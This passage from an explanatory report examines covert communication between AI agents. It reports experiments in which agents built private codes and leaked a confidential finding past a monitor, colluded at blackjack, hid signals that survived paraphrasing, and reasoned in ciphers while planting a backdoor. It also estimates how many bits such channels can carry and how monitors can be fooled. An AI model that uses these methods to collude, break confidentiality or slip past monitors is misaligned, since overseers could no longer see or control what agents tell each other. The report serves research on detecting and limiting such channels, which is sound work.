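Some agreement exists before two agents exchange anything. In experiments that openly allowed signalling, Dineen and colleagues asked separate copies of Sol to match the numbers 1 to 4 with four sentences about the weather. Senders and receivers both ordered the sentences from clear skies to a thunderstorm, and a fresh receiver read every message correctly. When the researchers made the sender use a conflicting order, the receiver got every message wrong at first and needed about eight rounds to correct itself. Sentences about a routine inspection gave the agents less basis for agreement. Even with the pairing that copies of Sol most favoured, a fresh receiver was right only 25% of the time.

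Agents can communicate a lot through shared expectations when the messages have an obvious order. The researchers built 64 sentences by combining times of day, weather and altitude, and a fresh receiver identified the right number 94% of the time (a perfect choice among 64 conveys six bits). When the sender used a less natural order, the receiver was right only 3% of the time after 24 rounds. Pairs of Sol agents also started at 91% accuracy with 64 strings of random letters, possibly because both agents sorted the strings alphabetically.

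Similar models may find it easier to guess each other's conventions. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) told vision-language models to develop a covert language. When the sender and receiver did not share the language in advance, pairs with similar architectures did better than mixed pairs. The gap was smaller when they did share it.

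A monitor built on the same model would share these expectations, but it would have a harder time recovering a meaning that comes from one pair of agents' past successes.

### A confidential finding in routine updates

In Dineen and colleagues' main experiment, the sender works for a security company and the receiver works for its customer. One of four network connections is malicious, and only the sender knows which. The sender is instructed to keep this confidential while writing a one-sentence update of 12 to 20 words on a public report. The report says only that some logs are available, a team has the case, the investigation is continuing and more updates will follow. The receiver then blocks one connection, and the pair scores a point if that connection is the malicious one.

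The report stays the same in every round, while the malicious connection changes at random. A monitor, also running on Sol, checks each update against the report, with instructions to block codes, disclosures and unsupported claims. It doesn't know the finding or see earlier rounds. The sender gets slightly more feedback than in the game with fixed summaries. It also sees which connection the receiver blocked, so after a wrong guess it knows how the receiver read its words.

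Over ten games of 60 rounds, accuracy between two Sol agents rose from about chance to 98.8%, or 158 of the 160 final checks. The monitor approved all of the final updates.

Several controls show that the receiver relied on both the updates and its history of earlier rounds. When the researchers replaced each update with a standard reply, accuracy fell to 27.5%, so the receiver could not have worked out the finding from the public report. In the outsider test, they kept the original updates but removed the receiver's history. Accuracy was 26.2%, which means that a fresh copy of Sol could hardly read the code. When they substituted an update written for a different finding, the receiver followed the substitute in all 160 cases. With only the latest eight rounds of history, the receiver still read an established code correctly 95.6% of the time.

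The updates differed very little. In the first game, updates for one finding said the investigation team "remains assigned", while updates for another said the assigned team was continuing to investigate. Some updates were more suspicious. Two of Sol's began with words whose initials spelled the name of the malicious connection, and 42 said the logs were under review or investigation, which the report did not support. A better monitor should have caught some of these.

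### Why some pairs failed

Five models took turns as the sender, with Sol as the receiver and monitor throughout:

| Sender | Final accuracy | Accuracy without the receiver's history | Updates delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 26.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 30.0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 30.6% | 10% |

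Sonnet's score is below chance because the monitor blocked nearly all of its final updates, and a blocked update counts as a failure. Opus succeeded in three of its ten games. In one of those, its code used the initials of adjectives. A receiver with no history still identified 13 of 16 findings, so that code was closer to a cipher than to a private meaning.

Terra's code did depend on history. Dineen and colleagues also checked whether the results for Sol and Terra came from the updates with initials or unsupported claims. After they excluded those updates, 228 remained. The receiver identified 220 of the findings when it had its history and 63 when it did not.

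Dineen and colleagues suggest that some models may have crossed a capability threshold. The scores alone can't establish this, because a sender that obeyed the instruction to keep the finding confidential would also leave the receiver at chance, as Luna did. The Claude models also wrote for a receiver and a monitor from another company, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

The results also seem to depend heavily on the details of the task. The researchers counted a channel as working if accuracy was at least 75% and fell by at least 30 points under each control. Only two of 20 Sol games met this criterion in an earlier confidential version of the task, which was the starting point for the version that reached 98.8%. All seven games met it in another version, which explicitly allowed the sender to signal through its wording but also used a different report and monitor.

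It is also unclear to what extent Sol broke the rule deliberately. A sender that repeats whatever wording scored well last time could leak the finding without planning to, since the score depends on the leak. The updates that spelled out a connection's name are much harder to explain that way.

### From accuracy to bits

If a receiver identifies one of four equally likely secrets with accuracy *a*, its guesses carry at least

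2 + *a* log<sub>2</sub> *a* + (1 − *a*) log<sub>2</sub> [(1 − *a*)/3] bits.

This is zero bits at 25% and two bits at 100%. At 98.8% it is about 1.9 bits per update, or one bit for every six to eleven words. The best early synonym programs hid a similar amount per sentence, but they used a code supplied by an engineer.

The game had only four findings, so it could not have measured more than two bits per update, and the result doesn't show how much an update could carry. Sending a 128-bit password at 1.9 bits per update would take nearly 70 updates. The agents would also need to agree to read the four meanings as digits, which nothing in this game would have taught them. The meanings they learned were useful only for the decision they had practised.

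### Rewriting the updates

In the first of two paraphrasing tests, Dineen and colleagues had another copy of Sol rewrite the final updates from the ten successful Sol games, using only the update and the public report. The receiver kept its history of the original wording. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%, at which level each update could convey as little as 0.14 bits.

Some of the rewrites changed the facts as well as the words. In 45 of 160 cases, for example, the rewrite changed the logs' status from available or awaiting review to under active review. The researchers judged that 28 rewrites kept the facts of an accurate original. The receiver had been right on all 28 originals but on only 12 of the rewrites, so changing the wording alone made it much less accurate.

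The paraphraser was much less effective when it was present from the start. In three new games, it rewrote every update, beginning with the first exchange. The sender had a record of its own words, the receiver saw only the rewrites, and neither was told about the paraphraser. The pairs learned more slowly but finished at 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% accuracy, compared with 100% in matching games without rewriting. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to at least 0.8 bits per update, and 87.5% to at least 1.3 bits.

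The task also left room for a meaning channel, because the sender could choose which facts to mention. Apart from the promise of further updates, the report contains three facts. A sender that mentions at least one of them can choose among seven combinations, which can carry up to 2.8 bits, more than enough to distinguish four findings. In the first Sol game without rewriting, the updates for one finding left out the team's assignment, while those for the other three mentioned it. A sender whose wording is always rewritten has a reason to rely more on such choices.

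The paraphraser's mistakes may also have helped. In the three games with continuous rewriting, it added 74 unsupported claims that the logs were under active review. If certain wording tended to produce that mistake, the mistake could have become a signal. Only ten of the 48 final rewrites kept the facts of an accurate original. The receiver got nine of those right, but it also got six right when a standard reply replaced them, so these cases are too few to show that a signal carried by wording alone survived the rewriting. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were only three games and the same model served as sender, receiver and paraphraser.

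### How artificial the game is

The game makes a private code unusually easy to learn because the pair's reward depends entirely on the secret and feedback is immediate and always accurate. Dineen and colleagues point out that agents in ordinary joint work also keep a history and learn whether they succeeded, but there the link between one secret and the outcome is usually weaker. If knowing the secret raised the success rate only from 50% to 60%, the agents would need to use the same code for about 100 rounds before the improvement stood out from chance by two standard deviations.

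The unchanging report also helps the receiver, because any difference between two updates is either a signal or random variation. If agents wrote about new events every day, the receiver would have to separate the signal from the news. Some evidence suggests it could. In the version that allowed signalling, the public report covered one of four inspections. When the researchers swapped in updates written for a different secret, the receiver followed the substitute in all 56 cases, including 47 in which the substitute came from another report. But the four reports were very similar, and the sender had permission to signal.

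The monitor's lack of history is the easiest condition for an operator to change. A monitor that kept the updates, the receiver's choices and the scores would have the same evidence as the receiver. In the game with fixed summaries, Dineen and colleagues built a simple lookup table from the guesses that had succeeded for each sentence. The table decoded 61% of Sonnet's final messages, compared with 65% for the receiver. In practice, it might be unclear which of the receiver's actions count as guesses, or the monitor might be able to decode the messages only after several secrets had leaked. Clearing the receiver's memory before every exchange would also break this kind of channel, but agents that work together often need to remember what they have done.

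### The blackjack demonstration

In September 2026 WIRED covered an experiment in which two AI agents cheated at blackjack through casual table talk. *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, from the University of Oxford, describes the game as one of several that Oxford researchers built to test whether a model's internal activity reveals collusion. One agent keeps track of the cards and secretly tells its partner when the remaining deck favours the player, so the partner knows when to bet more.

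Some press accounts made the cheating sound like the agents' own idea. The Ukrainian report *Штучний інтелект придумав таємну мову для змови і обдурив систему стеження* (InternetUA, 2026) says the agents developed the code spontaneously. The French report *Ces IA ont inventé un code secret pour tricher au blackjack* (Guyot, 2026) also presents the code as the AIs' invention.

The agents invented the codes, but the researchers told them to collude. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) assigned the two roles, told the agents they were a secret card-counting team, and gave them a private channel to agree on a signal before play. They also warned the agents that a monitor read everything said at the table, listed words to avoid, and told the signalling agent to vary its wording. At each hand, the researchers supplied the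 state of the count. The agents signalled through the type of sentence in one game and through how much the signalling agent said in another.

These codes worked only moderately well. Across the 20 games with cheating, the average correlation between the partner's bets and the count was 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was above 0.5 in 11 games and negative in three. The agents had agreed on a code before the first hand, so the experiment belongs with the tests of prompted models and is not evidence that private meanings arise through interaction.

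The monitors' results depended heavily on the information they had. The original monitor flagged one of the 20 games with cheating and none of the 20 honest ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40 when told only to look for anything suspicious. After the researchers described the card-counting threat, it caught 19 of the 20 cheating pairs but also flagged nine honest games. When they also gave it examples of this kind of cheating, it classified all 40 games correctly. With examples of rigged committee decisions instead, it caught 11 of the 20 and raised no false alarms.

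## Does paraphrasing remove the hidden message?

A trusted model paraphrases every message, and the receiver sees only the new version. Unlike monitoring, this doesn't depend on recognising a hidden signal before acting on it.

The system holds back each message the sender finishes. The paraphraser reads the message, often along with the task it belongs to, and rewords it. A second model or a person can then compare the two versions to catch any change in the facts. The system delivers the rewrite and keeps the original for the monitor.

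An ideal paraphraser would erase the signal carried by the choice between "begin" and "start" in the repair example. A less thorough one would leave part of it. If the paraphraser kept the sender's verb 40% of the time and otherwise chose between the two verbs at random, the receiver would be right 70% of the time. The choice of verb would then carry 0.12 bits instead of one, and the sender could still get its message through by repeating it enough times.

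### Measuring what gets through

Roger and Greenblatt worked out a test for paraphrasers in 2023. It has four steps:

1. The sender answers an ordinary question and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. The receiver tries to recover the string from the rewrite.
4. A judge scores the quality of the answer before and after the rewrite.

The last step stops the paraphraser from removing every code by deleting the answer, and stops the sender from hiding more information by making the answer worse.

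The researchers wrote programs to encode and decode the messages instead of relying on what models of the time could hide by themselves. Some programs were based on watermarks and others on instructions to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. GPT-3.5 did the paraphrasing. The researchers reasoned that if their codes were at least as good as any a model would come up with, whatever survived paraphrasing would be an upper limit on what a model could hide.

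To turn the results into bits, let *n* be the length of the hidden string and *f* the fraction of strings that the receiver recovers perfectly. The estimated capacity per answer is

C = n − f log<sub>2</sub>(1/f) − (1 − f) log<sub>2</sub>[(2<sup>n</sup> − 1)/(1 − f)].

The first term is the amount of information the sender encoded. The other two are the receiver's remaining uncertainty about whether the string arrived intact and, if it didn't, which of the other 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 strings the sender encoded. For a four-bit string that arrives intact half the time, C is about 1.05 bits. If it arrives intact one time in 16, as it would if the receiver guessed at random, C is zero.

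If a 30-bit string arrives intact in one answer out of ten and the other nine deliver nothing, C is about 2.5 bits. A low average can therefore hide an occasional complete success, which matters if one success is enough to do harm.

The formula also assumes that any error completely scrambles a string, which can make its estimate much too low. If each of 30 bits had an independent 10% chance of flipping, the whole string would survive only 4% of the time, and the formula would give about one bit. The true capacity would be about 16 bits, because a good error-correcting code could correct most of the errors. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates, one of which treats each bit separately, and reached the same conclusions.

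### The result from 2023

Several of the codes hid multiple bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality before paraphrasing, but almost all of them carried less than two bits afterwards. The answers averaged between about 750 and 1,300 bytes, so two bits per answer is at most 2.7 bits per kilobyte, which the researchers round up to 3. Ziegler and colleagues' system hid about one bit per word at its most readable setting, or roughly 170 bits per kilobyte.

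The ceiling is an average, and it depends on two conditions. The paraphraser had to know the question so that it could keep only what was relevant to the answer. The evaluation also had to penalise abnormal-looking answers, because some codes put the message in the text almost openly and the paraphraser sometimes copied it.

A simple model explains why such a crude code can work. Suppose the receiver notices the payload with probability *q*, and the paraphraser notices and removes it with the same probability, independently. The payload gets through when the receiver notices it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity for an *n*-bit payload is roughly *nq*(1 − *q*). For a 30-bit payload, this is 2.7 bits per answer at *q* = 0.9 and 7.5 bits at *q* = 0.5. A separate check for suspicious text caught most of these codes, but a code that the researchers adapted to the check still averaged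 two bits per answer after paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing reduced the quality of some kinds of text more than others. On 256 varied instructions, many of them open-ended, it reduced the performance of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers by 8%, as judged by GPT-4. On 254 mathematics questions, the loss was very small compared with the difference between the two models. The judge compared the apparent quality of the reasoning and ignored whether the final answer was correct, because a paraphraser can easily copy a final answer.

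The ceiling may be too high for a real model, because the programs could run many steps and share a code in advance, which a model acting alone might not manage. It may also be too low, because a model with long training might discover regularities of language that a human designer would never think of.

### What fits into 375 bytes

At 3 bits per kilobyte, 1,000 messages of one kilobyte each could carry 3,000 hidden bits, or 375 bytes. Whether that is a little or a lot depends on the secret:

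| Secret | Size in bits | Text needed at 3 bits per kilobyte |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | A third of a kilobyte |
| One of four options | 2 | Two thirds of a kilobyte |
| A 16-digit account number | 53 | 18 kilobytes |
| A 128-bit key | 128 | 43 kilobytes |
| About 60 words of plain text | 3,000 | 1,000 kilobytes |
| A one-megabyte file | 8,000,000 | 2.7 million kilobytes |

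Paraphrasing at this level would make it impractical to smuggle out a large file. Agents that wrote to each other every day could still leak a password before long, and paraphrasing would hardly delay a yes-or-no answer. These figures assume that the sender hides as much information as the ceiling allows and the receiver already knows the code, so a real pair of agents would probably need more text.

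Roger and Greenblatt conclude that encoded reasoning would be mostly useless if a paraphraser rewrote a model's reasoning as it went along and limited hidden information to 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a model that secretly tracked a coin through 20 flips would need nearly seven kilobytes to write down the 20 bits, for a calculation that takes a few lines when written openly. Their conclusion doesn't apply to two agents that need to share only a single fact, as in Schroeder de Witt's argument about strategic leaks.

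A more recent measurement is also higher. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 hid one of eight colours in each sentence of short passages from a science fiction novel. The receiver named the right colour 95.7% of the time before another model rewrote the text and 54.8% of the time afterwards, compared with 12.5% for guessing. By the 2023 formula, the rewriting reduced the capacity from about 39 bits per kilobyte to about 14.

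Fourteen bits is nearly five times the earlier ceiling, and would bring the total for 1,000 messages to about 1,750 bytes. The two results are not directly comparable, because a sender that rewrites fiction probably has more freedom than one that has to answer a question well, and the sender that rewrote fiction was also a newer model. But the difference is a good reason not to treat 3 bits per kilobyte as a constant.

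### The freedom left in the meaning

Agents can still hide information in the meaning of their text, even if the paraphraser is ideal. The amount is limited, as described earlier, by the entropy of the meaning, which Motwani and colleagues call semantic entropy. Their proof assumes that an agent first draws a meaning and then draws a wording for it, and that the paraphraser redraws only the wording.

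They argue that, in practice, no sender reaches this limit on average. Readers can't always recover a unique meaning from a text. For example, "she has wings" may describe a bird or be a metaphor. Methods of hiding information are also imperfect.

Nobody has precisely measured the semantic entropy of an ordinary answer. Roger and Greenblatt estimated the total entropy of answers by Llama 2, an open model, at 783 bits for an average answer of 1,274 bytes, or about 615 bits per kilobyte. This total includes the model's choices of both wording and meaning. If only 1% of it concerned meaning, an ideal paraphraser would leave room for about 6 bits of hidden message per kilobyte, twice the ceiling measured in 2023. That ceiling applies to the codes the researchers built, and the theorem allows for better ones.

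An operator could also let the paraphraser change the meaning, by dropping remarks that seem irrelevant or replacing one example with another. Motwani and colleagues warn that this can make the agents' histories diverge. Suppose the repair agent mentions that a road is icy and the paraphraser removes the remark. The next day the repair agent writes that the road is now clear, and the parts agent doesn't know which road it means. To avoid such mistakes, the paraphraser would have to understand the task about as well as the agents do.

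### Signals that adapt to the paraphraser

Paraphrasing may remove a code that nobody designed to withstand it much more easily than one that developed under paraphrasing. Mathew and colleagues found that hidden signals can survive paraphrasing when training optimises them to do so, and Dineen and colleagues cite this result as background to their own tests. In the hiring task, the forbidden fact about each applicant takes only one bit to convey.

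This result is compatible with the 2023 ceiling of 3 bits per kilobyte, because a summary of about a kilobyte carries only one bit. In the hiring task, one bit is all the receiver needs. An operator who looked only at the rate would therefore think the defence had succeeded, even though the forbidden fact still affected the hiring decisions.

It also matters whether paraphrasing starts before or after the models learn a code. In Roger and Greenblatt's design, the developer trains the main model, freezes it and only then trains the paraphraser. Roger and Greenblatt left out codes that exploited quirks of their particular paraphraser, because a developer could train those quirks away. If the paraphraser is already present while the agents learn, training rewards only the signals that get past it, so those grow stronger and the rest die out. In Dineen and colleagues' incident reports, rewriting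 cut accuracy from 98.8% to 45% for codes that were already established, but it was much less effective when it began with the first message.

A developer could keep the advantage by leaving the paraphraser out of joint training and choosing one the agents haven't encountered. This is harder with agents that learn during use, because they can adapt to the paraphraser from ongoing feedback. Changing the paraphraser periodically might force them to start over, though these experiments don't test that.

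### Six codes and two paraphrasers

Anwar and colleagues compared how well rewriting removes different kinds of code. In their task, a model summarises a loan application and then decides, from the summary alone, whether to accept it. The correct decision depends entirely on the applicant's nationality, which the summary doesn't state. The financial details point to the right decision only about 70% of the time, so a model that does better must be getting the nationality from the summary.

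The researchers fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on six codes, each of which hid the nationality as a single bit. Two used the formatting of the summary, two used its wording, and two changed what it said about the applicant. The untrained version of the same model then rewrote 1,000 summaries for each code, once with instructions for light rewriting and once with instructions to disrupt anything that might carry a hidden message. The table shows how often the receiver made the right decision:

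| What carried the bit | Original | Light rewriting | Heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting of headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting of lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two synonyms | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Content of the summary, first code | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Content of the summary, second code | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Light rewriting removed only one of the six codes. It mostly rearranged the original phrases. Depending on the code, 46% to 74% of the neighbouring word pairs in the rewrite also appeared in the original. Heavy rewriting replaced most of these pairs and damaged the four codes in formatting and wording much more. Neither kind of rewriting had much effect on the two codes in the content, as expected from the theorem about meaning.

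Some of the weaker signals would still be usable if they were repeated. At 61% accuracy, a receiver could recover a bit about 98% of the time by taking a majority vote over some 80 summaries carrying the same bit, if the errors were independent. The 38% accuracy for synonyms is below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The paraphraser may have tended to swap one word for the other. If so, the rewrite still contained a trace of the signal, and a receiver that detected the swap would be right 62% of the time by reversing its readings.

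A paraphraser is given only the summary, so it repeats the summary's claims, true or false. One of the two codes in the summary's content added concerns that had no basis in the application. A monitor could have caught that code by comparing the summary with the application, with or without paraphrasing.

### The damage to the facts

A model compared originals with their rewrites in a sample of 600 pairs and judged that heavy rewriting had damaged the content in 16% of cases, compared with 3% for light rewriting. For the synonym code, the share was 24%. Anwar and colleagues give examples in which annual expenses became monthly ones, a twelvefold error, and 12 years became "a decade and a half".

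Errors like these accumulate when agents pass information along a chain. If each rewrite independently has a 16% chance of damaging the content, a message has only about a 17% chance of getting through ten rewrites undamaged. With light rewriting, that chance would be 74%.

Heavy paraphrasing also made the system more lenient. The researchers rewrote 2,000 ordinary summaries that contained no hidden code and gave them to a model trained on normal summaries. Overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, but accuracy on applications that deserved rejection fell from 67% to 59%, while accuracy on those that deserved acceptance rose from 71% to 74%. Vague language had obscured the high expenses and other bad signs that should have led to a rejection. An operator who checked only overall accuracy might not notice the change.

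Damage to the facts also makes it harder to tell whether a code was ever there. A receiver may do worse after a rewrite because it lost the signal or because it lost a fact. Anwar and colleagues separated the two by giving the same summaries to an outsider, a copy of the model that had learned the task from ordinary summaries. The outsider's accuracy changed by less than three percentage points across versions, so most of the receiver's losses came from the broken code. After heavy rewriting of the synonym code, the outsider did better than the receiver by 32 points, because the receiver kept relying on a signal that was now misleading. Developers face the same ambiguity when they use paraphrasing to test production models for encoded reasoning.

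These experiments show that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would in practice. The researchers planted clear, simple codes through fine-tuning, and a code that emerged on its own during reinforcement learning might be noisier and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also give a writer unusual freedom to choose what to emphasise. Arithmetic gives less, although even there the choice of which method to try first can carry information.

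### Translating a code into plain language

A paraphraser can make a hidden message harmless without destroying it, by writing it out so that the monitor can read it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to do this for the coin problems, using reasoning from a model that had learned to write code words in place of "heads" and "tails".

The training reduced the steganographic gap, which is how much more a text helps a reader who knows the code than an equally able reader who doesn't. A paraphraser can close this gap by making the text useless to both readers or useful to both. To prevent the first outcome, the researchers also penalised rewrites that changed the answer of the reader who knew the code. The trained paraphraser nearly closed the gap, mainly by making the text more useful to the reader who didn't know the code. A second paraphraser, trained only to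 preserve the answer, didn't have this effect.

The method needs a task with known answers and a copy of the receiver to test against. The researchers tried it on a code that a person could guess.

A translated message would still give the receiving agent the forbidden fact unless the monitor read the rewrite before delivery and blocked it. In the incident reports of Dineen and colleagues, the paraphraser ran after the monitor and was followed only by a format check, so nobody could catch a disclosure or an error that the rewriting introduced.

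### Choosing the paraphraser

A strong paraphrasing model preserves more of the content, but it may also preserve the hidden message, either because it recognises the message and carries it over or because it shares habits with the sender that lead it to choose the same wording. For this reason Roger and Greenblatt recommend a paraphraser that is too weak to read and keep the hidden information.

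This is practical only if the weaker model can rewrite work that it couldn't have produced. On the mathematics questions, GPT-3.5 kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage when it rewrote GPT-4's reasoning, and did better than when it wrote new reasoning with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. The researchers warn that the approach could fail if the best model in use becomes far more capable than the best model that can't hide messages. The prompted tests and *StegoBench* suggest that even fairly small models can learn simple codes, which leaves few models that are certain to be too weak to hide messages.

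The paraphraser can also add a signal of its own. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. They filtered the paraphrases strictly for accuracy and trained a second model on them. The second model's preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and the effect persisted even when the text contradicted the preference. This doesn't show that a paraphraser would help two agents communicate, because the second model acquired a trait through training and didn't decode a message. But a developer who stores paraphrased messages and later trains models on them could pass on the paraphraser's influence, since even accurate paraphrases can carry it.

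### Text that has to stay exact

Some text can't be reworded. A program stops working if someone changes the wrong symbol, and a reworded quotation is no longer a quotation. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a large prime number that a program needs for encryption. A paraphraser might suspect that the number carries a hidden message but be unable to produce another suitable prime. Roger and Greenblatt also expect paraphrasing to harm poetry and other writing that depends on exact wording.

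Their remedy is to restrict the sender's choices before the paraphraser sees the text. An evaluator can penalise an unusual example when a standard one would do, or require prime numbers from a common cryptographic library. Coding standards can limit arbitrary decisions in a program, such as the order of two independent steps. These restrictions also make the text easier to check.

In most messages between agents, only part of the text needs this treatment. An operator could paraphrase the explanation around a piece of code and use a program to put the code into a standard format. The names, numbers and structure of the code would still leave some room for a hidden message.

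### Cost, length and number

Roger and Greenblatt calculated that using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase everything GPT-4 wrote would have raised the price of the output by only 5% in 2023. The delay was a bigger problem. GPT-3.5 was only about twice as fast as GPT-4, so paraphrasing a message added about 50% to the time needed to produce it. That delay would be acceptable for a weekly report but a problem for agents that exchange hundreds of short messages, each of which has to wait for the one before.

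An operator can also limit how much the agents write, since the total leak is at most the leak per kilobyte times the number of kilobytes. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a pair that exchanges 20 one-kilobyte messages a day could leak a 128-bit key in a little over two days. At two messages a day, leaking it would take about three weeks. Under either limit, the first message could still carry a yes-or-no answer.

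A fixed form limits small leaks more than paraphrasing does because it restricts the meaning as well as the wording. Suppose the repair agent may enter only one of five weekdays and one of three urgency levels. The form has 15 possible versions, so it can carry at most 3.9 bits, including the legitimate information. If a monitor can check both entries against the repair schedule, the sender has no freedom left in the text. The paraphraser is then unnecessary, but the agents can't tell each other anything the form's designer didn't foresee.

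Even with a fixed form, the sender may be able to choose when to send a message or whether to send one. Rewriting doesn't affect that choice, so the operator would also have to deliver the forms on a fixed schedule.

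## Can a hidden code be detected from behaviour or from inside the model?

Paraphrasing can weaken a hidden code without revealing whether there was one. An operator who suspects two agents of colluding may find no evidence in their messages, because a perfectly hidden payload makes no statistical difference to the text. But a code is useful only if it changes what the receiver does. If the parts agent learns from the word "begin" that the budget is spent and carries on exactly as before, the leak has had no effect. If the agent does act differently, an operator can often observe the change.

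The behavioural tests compare the receiver with a second model that is given the same messages but not the code, because ordinary messages also change what the receiver does. A change alone therefore does not prove there is a hidden code.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues measure the difference between the two readers with the steganographic gap. Each reader answers a question that the monitor has chosen, once without the text and once with it. If R<sub>0</sub> and R<sub>1</sub> are the receiver's accuracy without and with the text, and C<sub>0</sub> and C<sub>1</sub> are the comparison model's, then

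gap = (R<sub>1</sub> − R<sub>0</sub>) − (C<sub>1</sub> − C<sub>0</sub>).

Suppose the receiver and the comparison model each start out 50% confident that the repair budget is spent. The message is a request for a cheaper part, which any reader could take as a hint, so the comparison model's confidence rises to 60%. The receiver also knows what "begin" means in the code, so its confidence rises to 90%. The receiver gains 40 percentage points and the comparison model gains 10, a gap of 30 points. Dividing that gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means the comparison model could not get three quarters of the benefit that the receiver got from the message.

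The formula subtracts each reader's starting accuracy because the receiver may already know more than the comparison model. If reading the message raised the receiver's accuracy from 70% to 90% and the comparison model's from 50% to 70%, the receiver would still be 20 points ahead, but the gap calculated by the formula would be zero because both gained 20 points.

A monitor can replace accuracy with any score that suits the risk, such as money lost. The gap depends on how much the hidden information helps with the chosen question. Even one bit produces a large gap if it settles a loan decision, so the measure is well suited to the small, strategic leaks that Schroeder de Witt describes, which a limit on capacity would not stop. A hidden message about something else produces no gap, however long it is.

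### Codes of known strength

Anwar and colleagues first checked the measure on codes they controlled. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and coin problems. The researchers disguised some of the words with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, and showed the result to a second copy of the model. As the share of disguised words rose from none to all, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. This confirms that the measure tracks how much a reader is missing. The test is only weak evidence that the measure can detect a real code, because the receiver always saw the plain version and so never had to decode anything.

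The coin problems provided a more realistic test. One model had learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. When a model that had learned no code words read the four-word code, the normalised gap was 0.92. When the two-word model read it, the gap was only 0.29, perhaps because that model could infer the meaning of the other two words from context. The model with no code words had a gap of 0.70 on the two-word code, which also contained two words it hadn't learned, so the number of unfamiliar words doesn't explain the difference.

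The gap therefore depends heavily on the comparison model's ability and effort. Comparison models closed part of the gap when they had more room to reason about the two-word code, and they more often stated explicitly what "Sun" and "Moon" meant. A much smaller comparison model produced negative gaps on lightly disguised text because it had more to gain from reading any model's reasoning. A positive gap may also arise without a code if the comparison model is less capable than the receiver. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several comparison models. If capable ones still fall behind the receiver, a code becomes more likely.

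Another copy of the receiver's model best matches its ability, but is also the most likely to share its code. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to plant a backdoor in a program while writing its reasoning in a cipher that replaced pairs of letters. The receiver and a comparison model then each had to find the secret input that would trigger the backdoor. The gap in their performance grew as the training examples increased from 2,000 to 6,000, but it was smaller when the comparison model was GPT-4.1 than when it was GPT-5. This may be because models from one family share habits that help them read each other, or because GPT-5 was more reluctant to attempt the task.

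The result can also depend on which question is asked. ROT13 doesn't change digits, so a reader can often work out the answer to a disguised mathematics problem from the numbers, and the gap stays near zero. (In their first test, the researchers had spelled out the numbers to prevent this.) The gap rose sharply when the question was whether the same text contained a remark about being tested. Similarly, a monitor that asks about prices could miss a coded message about a takeover.

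### Influence without a secret

A sender can influence the receiver through tone without producing any gap. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model on a version of the loan task in which the correct decision was always to reject English applicants and accept Welsh ones, and they penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones. Its decisions based on the summary were about 90% accurate, compared with the roughly 70% possible from income and expenses alone.

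An untrained model that read the summaries reached about 88% accuracy, as did the trained one. The untrained model gained about twice as much from the summaries because it started from a lower accuracy. Neither model could tell the applicant's nationality from the summary. The tone worked as an open recommendation that any capable reader would follow.

By this definition, the summaries contain no steganography, but they still lead to decisions based on nationality. An operator who tested only for a gap would clear this model. The same could be true of Mathew and colleagues' hiring experiment if the hiring model was partly responding to an enthusiastic tone. A public code can also become private. Anwar and colleagues report that Farquhar and colleagues, who designed the loan task, found that a model first used tone and, after much longer training, moved to a code that an untrained model couldn't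 read as well.

The gap also has practical limits. It only captures effects that appear during the test, so it would miss a receiver that stores a hidden fact and acts on it a month later. A receiver that recognises the test could do badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues think this would be difficult, because the receiver would have to match the comparison model's accuracy without knowing which model that was. In all of their experiments, a single model both wrote the text and used it. They say the method extends easily to two agents, but they didn't test this.

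### Training a fresh model on the text

Anwar and colleagues describe and criticise a different method, which Anthropic uses to look for encoded reasoning in its own models. Anthropic collects the chains of thought that a model writes after reinforcement learning and has another model paraphrase them. It then trains one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on the originals performs better, their exact wording may have contained something useful. As of April 2026, Anwar and colleagues knew of no other leading developer that had publicly reported a test for encoded reasoning.

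This approach doesn't require anyone to guess what the code is about, but both outcomes are hard to interpret. The two copies may show no difference even when there is a code, either because the code is in the meaning and survives paraphrasing, so both copies benefit from it, or because the base model fails to learn it from the examples available. The copies can also differ when there is no code, if the paraphraser drops a legitimate step.

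### Rewording a logged message

Denamganaï proposes a test based on the receiver's own decisions, so the monitor doesn't have to choose a question. The monitor takes the prompt that the receiver saw before a past decision, rewords the sender's latest message without changing its meaning, and runs the model again. If the receiver was following a code in the wording, it should now decide differently. The monitor then repeats this with an outsider, whose decision should barely change. The outsider is a fresh copy of the same model with the receiver's role and the public history, but without the receiver's private instructions, memory or notes.

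The size of a reaction is the total variation distance between the decisions before and after rewording,

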